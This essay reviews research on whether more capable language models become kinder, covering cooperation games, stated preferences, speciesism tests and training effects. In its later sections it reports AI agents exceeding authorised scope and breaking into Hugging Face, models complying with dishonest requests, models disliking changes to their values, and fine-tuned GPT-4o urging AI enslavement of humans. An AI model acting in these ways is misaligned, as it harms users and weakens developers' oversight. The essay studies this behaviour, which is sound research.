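*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models across 38 games. The models performed similarly in games of strategy and coordination, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Which company made a model predicted its cooperation better than its size, its generation or whether it used reasoning.

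Cooperation rates moved in opposite directions over time in OpenAI's "Mini" models and Google's Flash models. OpenAI's fell from 50% to 39% and then to 6% over three generations, while Google's rose from 8% to 57%. Someone who had followed only one of these series would have concluded either that cooperation grows with capability or that it disappears, depending on the company.

Affonso's data also include two models with their reasoning switched on and off. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate was 39% to 40% either way, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's was 27% with reasoning and 29% without. So the large drop that Li and Shirado saw in GPT-4o was evidently not a general effect of longer reasoning.

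Larger models from Anthropic and OpenAI cooperated more than smaller ones, which favours the hopeful view. Anthropic's larger models cooperated about 70% of the time and its smaller ones about 40%, while OpenAI's full-sized GPT-5.4 reached 48%, far above the small GPT-5 models. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the nine larger models played only against fixed strategies, while most of the small models also played against one another and so met some partners that almost never cooperated. Partners make a big difference. Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after a partner had cooperated, but under 5% of the time after a partner had defected. Affonso also ran only one trial of each combination for the larger models, and his trial counts for the two parts of the study add up to more than the total he reports. The extreme differences between companies are probably real, but the smaller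 differences need checking.

### When helping is free

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested cooperation in a setting where a sensible player had no reason to defect. Ten copies of a model worked on tasks that each required several pieces of information, most of which other copies held. Senders kept the information they shared, so they lost nothing by sharing it. The instructions were to cooperate and maximise the whole group's revenue. A simple program completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds by always asking for what it needed and always sending what others asked for.

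Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of that and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 65%. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17%, though the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Across eight models, the correlation between general capability and performance was 0.16. With so few models, that is compatible with anything from a fairly strong negative relationship to a strong positive one (roughly −0.6 to 0.8).

Yadav and colleagues found that some capable models failed to help when they had nothing to lose by helping. To test whether the models were unwilling or unable, they automated one side of the exchange. When a program answered every request for information, o3's groups reached 95% of the maximum, so o3 could ask for information and finish tasks. When a program made all the requests and o3 only had to answer them, its groups reached 15%. Groups of models like o3 did better when the models received a small bonus for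 each piece of information they sent, which suggests that they were responding to their own revenue although the instructions were about the group's.

This is worse than keeping one's points in a prisoner's dilemma, because helping would have required no sacrifice. But o3-mini's results suggest some caution about calling it unwillingness. It answered 95% of requests when copies of itself made them, yet its groups fell from 50% to 17% when the program made the requests instead. The model may have been overwhelmed by requests rather than determined to withhold information.

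### What larger models say they want

All these games measure how a model treats another player. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models directly what state of the world they would prefer. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. They then used the choices to estimate a utility, or score, for each outcome.

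More capable models had more consistent preferences. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three options produced circular preferences, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. Jessica Taylor expects intelligence to make preferences more consistent in this way, but consistent preferences aren't necessarily kind, since a machine that always prefers more cubes to fewer is perfectly consistent.

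More capable models also had more similar preferences. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models learned from much the same text, which would explain the similarity even if the models weren't all approaching the moral truth.

One encouraging point of agreement was that the more capable models mostly disliked outcomes in which an AI gains power by force. Like Gandhi refusing the pill, they also disliked having their own values changed, which is good news only if those values are good.

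Other preferences were ugly. To compare unlike things, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to each,

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

where *N* is how many units there are, for example how many people from one country survive. They could then work out how many units of one thing a model would trade for another. GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American ones, and its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. When someone asks it outright, the same model may deny preferring one nationality to another.

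The curve's logarithmic shape is a reason to doubt that these numbers measure concern for people. Going from 1 survivor to 10 adds as much value as going from 10 to 100, so the next 90 survivors count for no more than the 9 before them. People also become numb to large numbers, but someone who wanted each survivor to live for their own sake would value 90 lives more than 9.

Later work has challenged the idea that larger models have stable values. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) tested models on "ladders" of statements that differ by degree. A model with coherent values should prefer each step to the one below. Reasoning seemed to matter more than size. The smallest model scored 58% with reasoning on, while two larger models scored 54% and 41% without it. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's ranking of countries changed with its deployment setting, and *When Preferences Fail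 to Become Incentives* (2026) reported a gap between models' stated preferences and their behavior.

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) looked at dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one group or another. A tenfold increase in a model's size brought its choices about 21% closer to human ones. At that rate, halving the distance would take a model nearly 900 times as large. But moving closer to human choices makes a model kinder only if those choices are kind. In the original Moral Machine survey, for instance, people strongly preferred to spare humans over animals.

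### Boots made of buffalo

Animals can neither repay a model nor vote to regulate it, so they provide a better test of kindness than another player does. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) tested models on 1,003 statements that take the use of animals for granted, such as a remark about how durable the speaker's new buffalo-hide boots are. Models had to judge whether each statement was speciesist, meaning that it discriminates against animals, and whether it was morally wrong. Leading models recognise such statements as speciesist but rarely condemn them, according to the summary of the result in *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026).

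That resembles a con artist, who knows what is wrong with fraud but commits it anyway. It also resembles most people who own leather boots. The models learned from these people's writing, and may have picked up both the concept of speciesism and the common view that wearing leather is acceptable.

Neither answer shows what a model would do for an animal. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* criticizes earlier tests on this ground, because they only ask for text, and instead tests models that can act using tools. A model might write a moving paragraph about bulls and still buy tickets to a bullfight. We still lack a comparison of small and large models from the same family, with the same training, on decisions that affect animals.

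### Staying within bounds

Developers pay more attention to whether a system does what they authorised. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

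These events count against the view that greater capability alone makes a system safe. They are weaker evidence about kindness, because staying within instructions is different from caring about people. The nurse was being kind when she annoyed her manager, while an assistant to the con artist who never exceeded his authority would still help sell useless pills.

Affonso cites an experiment by Köbis and colleagues in which AI agents complied with requests to act dishonestly 79% to 98% of the time, compared with 42% for humans. A measure of obedience would therefore rank the AI agents above the humans.

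Conversely, a system can exceed its authority without intending harm. It might be trying too hard to finish its task, or even trying to help someone. Developers still have good reason to insist on obedience, because they can't yet check an agent's intentions but can check whether it opened a file without permission.

### Making a model malicious without making it cleverer

The clearest evidence about what makes a model kind or malicious comes from changing its training while keeping its capability roughly fixed. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which an assistant gave users insecure code without warning them. They then asked the model a set of questions about other subjects, and about 20% of its answers were malicious. It said that AIs should enslave humans, and it gave dangerous advice to people who had asked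 for help. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to the same questions.

The extra training is very unlikely to have changed GPT-4o's intelligence much, but it changed how the model treated people, including in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. If intelligence had kept GPT-4o well behaved, a few thousand bad examples should not have been enough to make it behave badly.

In another version of the experiment, the model learned from the same faulty code, but the user in each example had asked for it to use in teaching a computer security class. That model did not turn malicious, so the code itself wasn't the cause. It seems to have mattered whether the examples showed someone deceiving a person who trusted them.

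Training explains the differences between companies' models better than intelligence does. Developers teach their models to be helpful, and Li and Shirado think this explains why ordinary models give so readily. They suggest that reasoning models' more calculating behaviour also comes from how people built them, because some reasoning techniques derive from programs designed to beat people at poker. The link to poker is speculative, but developers do commonly reward reasoning models for correct answers to mathematics and programming problems, which don't involve treating anyone kindly. As models grow, they may get better at winning or become more considerate, depending on which their developers reward. Kindness or selfishness that comes from training is therefore weak evidence that intelligence itself makes minds kind or selfish.
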